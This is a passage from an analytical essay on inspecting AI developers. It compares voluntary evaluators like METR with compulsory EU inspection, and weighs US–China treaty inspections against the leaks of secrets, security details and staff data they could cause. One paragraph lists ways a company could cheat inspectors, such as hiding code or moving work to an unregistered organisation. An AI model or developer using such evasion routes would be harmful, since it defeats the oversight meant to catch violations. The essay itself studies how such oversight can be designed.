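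The public may nevertheless learn less from compulsory inspections. METR publicly reported that Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was just below two. A Commission official who read the same estimate might have to keep it confidential. Unlike METR, though, the official could start a process that ends with an order to change the model or take it off the market. Outsiders can therefore weigh some of a voluntary evaluator's evidence themselves, but with an official inspector they have to trust the authority to act on evidence they may never see.

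The threat of a fine will also make staff more careful about what they tell inspectors. An engineer who tells METR about a broken alarm helps to get it fixed, but telling the AI Office could also create evidence for a case years later. The company's lawyers will want to approve every answer, which may end most of the informal questions that make embedded work so useful. The Commission could reduce this problem by treating faults that a company reports promptly more leniently than faults it hides.

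Officials are under less pressure than nonprofits to please a developer, because they don't depend on the developer to invite them back. But they face political pressure. For example, the Commission might hesitate to fine an American company, even with strong evidence, if it feared a trade dispute with Washington.

Legal orders also override the interests of people outside the dispute. When inspection is voluntary, a developer can refuse to open agent logs that contain its customers' medical letters. Under an order it may have to hand them over, and the customers' privacy then depends on how strictly the Commission applies the "strictly necessary" rule. Refusing to share personal data, unlike refusing to share trade secrets, may sometimes protect a company's customers rather than the company itself.

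Voluntary and compulsory inspection probably work better together than either alone. Evaluators already inside a company can find problems through ordinary conversation, and the developer has more reason to treat them well if an inspector with a legal order could come next.

### Inspectors from a rival state

The United States and China would have to agree by treaty to open their laboratories to each other, because no authority can order them to do so. Such a treaty would most likely limit the development of advanced AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to check compliance with one. Some, such as satellite images and customs records, need no permission. Others rely on special chips. Three require inspectors at data centres, chip factories and the offices of AI developers.

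Methods that work from outside reveal little about a company's secrets, but inspectors can answer only simple questions with them. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts for 30 days and its chips perform a trillion operations per joule of energy. The centre uses about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ joules, so its chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. An inspector with only an electricity meter could rule out a training run of 10²⁷ operations there that month. The meter couldn't show whether the chips were used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

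Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors inside a developer review code, interview key staff, and check that the company runs only authorised programs and has its safeguards in place. To protect trade secrets, the inspectors might receive only enough access to verify that no forbidden training run is taking place, without learning exactly what the company's models are doing. The proposal also lists ways a company could cheat, including hiding code and moving the work to an organisation that hasn't registered as an AI developer. Inspectors at the registered companies would not see that organisation, much as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the years before the 1991 Gulf War.

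AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes much further. Under its plan for "whole-lab inspection", Chinese and American inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code repositories and records of computing use, but not change anything. They could also question employees and use AI agents to search the records for violations.

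The plan requires all this access because inspectors would enforce detailed rules. They might limit how long agents can work unsupervised, check whether the largest computing jobs are for research on more capable models, or allow further training of a finished model only in approved subjects such as medicine. Electricity records wouldn't be enough to check compliance with such rules. A cap on the total size of training runs would be a cruder way to slow AI down, but it would expose far less. The choice of rule largely determines how much inspectors have to see, so negotiators who want to protect secrets should start by deciding which rule they want to enforce.

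### How much more would leak

AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argues that this would be little worse than the present. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on Slack. States can bribe or threaten staff, hack networks and tamper with hardware. A company that tried to race ahead would lose its secrets to its rival anyway.

The force of this argument depends on how likely a secret is to leak without inspectors. If that chance is *p*, and inspectors would pass on a secret that hadn't already leaked with probability *q*, they raise the total chance of a leak by

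(1 − *p*) × *q*

If *q* is 90 per cent, inspectors add 9 percentage points when *p* is 90 per cent and 63 points when *p* is 30 per cent.

There is some evidence that *p* is high. The security reviews reported in December suggested that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably keep out skilled government hackers. But this doesn't show that hackers have stolen their secrets. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts, and they would have had less reason to do this if they already had the model's weights and training methods. Perhaps Chinese spies have secrets that they don't share with Chinese companies. Even so, the episode is evidence against the idea that everything valuable leaks quickly.

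Inspectors could also do harm by leaking a secret that spies would have obtained anyway, because the leak would come sooner. If a training method loses half its value every six months and spies usually need a year to obtain it, an inspector who sent it to their home country on the day of its discovery would make the leak four times as damaging.

A slowdown would reduce some of this damage, because a rival that must obey the same limits can't fully exploit what it learns. But if the treaty collapsed, both sides would keep their knowledge, and a leader that had shown its methods to its closest rival would start the new race with a smaller advantage. This worry is realistic, since American and Russian nuclear inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

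AI Frontiers' argument also covers only trade secrets. Inspectors who read a company's internal messages would learn how its security works, which could help their government steal the weights. They would also learn which employees had debts, grievances or parents in China. Their government could use this to coerce employees into spying, a risk the plan warns about, mentioning Chinese nationals at American companies in particular.

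If each side can already steal almost everything, its spies should also notice most violations, so it might not need the inspectors in the AI Frontiers plan. A fair reply is that stealing one good idea takes only one insider, while showing that a company has broken no rules requires a view of everything it does. Inspectors could also present their evidence openly, which spies rarely can. But if inspectors need that wider view, they would see a great deal that spies don't.

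The claim that inspections would add little to existing leaks is therefore believable for ideas that already circulate among researchers, but not for recent discoveries, security details or personal information. Trusted hardware and shared data centres might eventually protect some of these. AI Frontiers is probably right that a treaty needn't wait for these safeguards if governments consider an unrestrained race more dangerous than the leaks.

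### Who has inspected whom in arms control

Rival states have often inspected each other directly. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Uppsala University, analysed 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms-control agreements. Of the 61 mechanisms in agreements between two parties, 58 had the parties inspect each other. In agreements with more members, only 53 per cent of mechanisms did, while 26 per cent used a body created by the treaty and 21 per cent used an existing outside body.

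A deal between the United States and China would therefore follow precedent if each sent its own inspectors. The precedent is weaker than 58 out of 61 suggests, because one treaty can contain many mechanisms and negotiators copy from earlier agreements. The figures also cover only what states agreed to, not whether the inspections caught cheating or leaked secrets.

The kind of access also differed in the study's data. States that inspected each other concentrated on particular items, such as individual weapons, while international bodies more often had access to whole areas. According to AI Frontiers, Americans and Russians counted warheads on each other's bases. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Counting chips in a data centre would be similar, but reading a company's code and work logs would reveal the kind of detail that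 the covers hid.

International bodies ran only 21 per cent of all mechanisms in the data, but they carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating. A state may find it easier to admit a neutral inspector than one sent by its accuser. An international body could also report only whether a company had broken the rules, and keep the details of its code from the rival government. However, some of its inspectors might still be loyal to their own countries.

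Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight, in which governments inspect laboratories, while preparing for an international inspectorate. This may be sensible, but their data cover states inspecting other states, so the data don't show how well a government would supervise companies.

When a state voluntarily joins a treaty, inspection is still compulsory for the companies it opens to inspectors. One model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit private chemical plants. If an American company refuses them entry, the US government has to obtain a warrant. The Senate approved the convention in 1997 on the condition that samples taken in the United States not be sent to laboratories abroad. An AI treaty could adopt the same condition for code, logs and weights. Inspectors would then analyse everything in the developer's country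 and take home only their conclusions and what they remembered.
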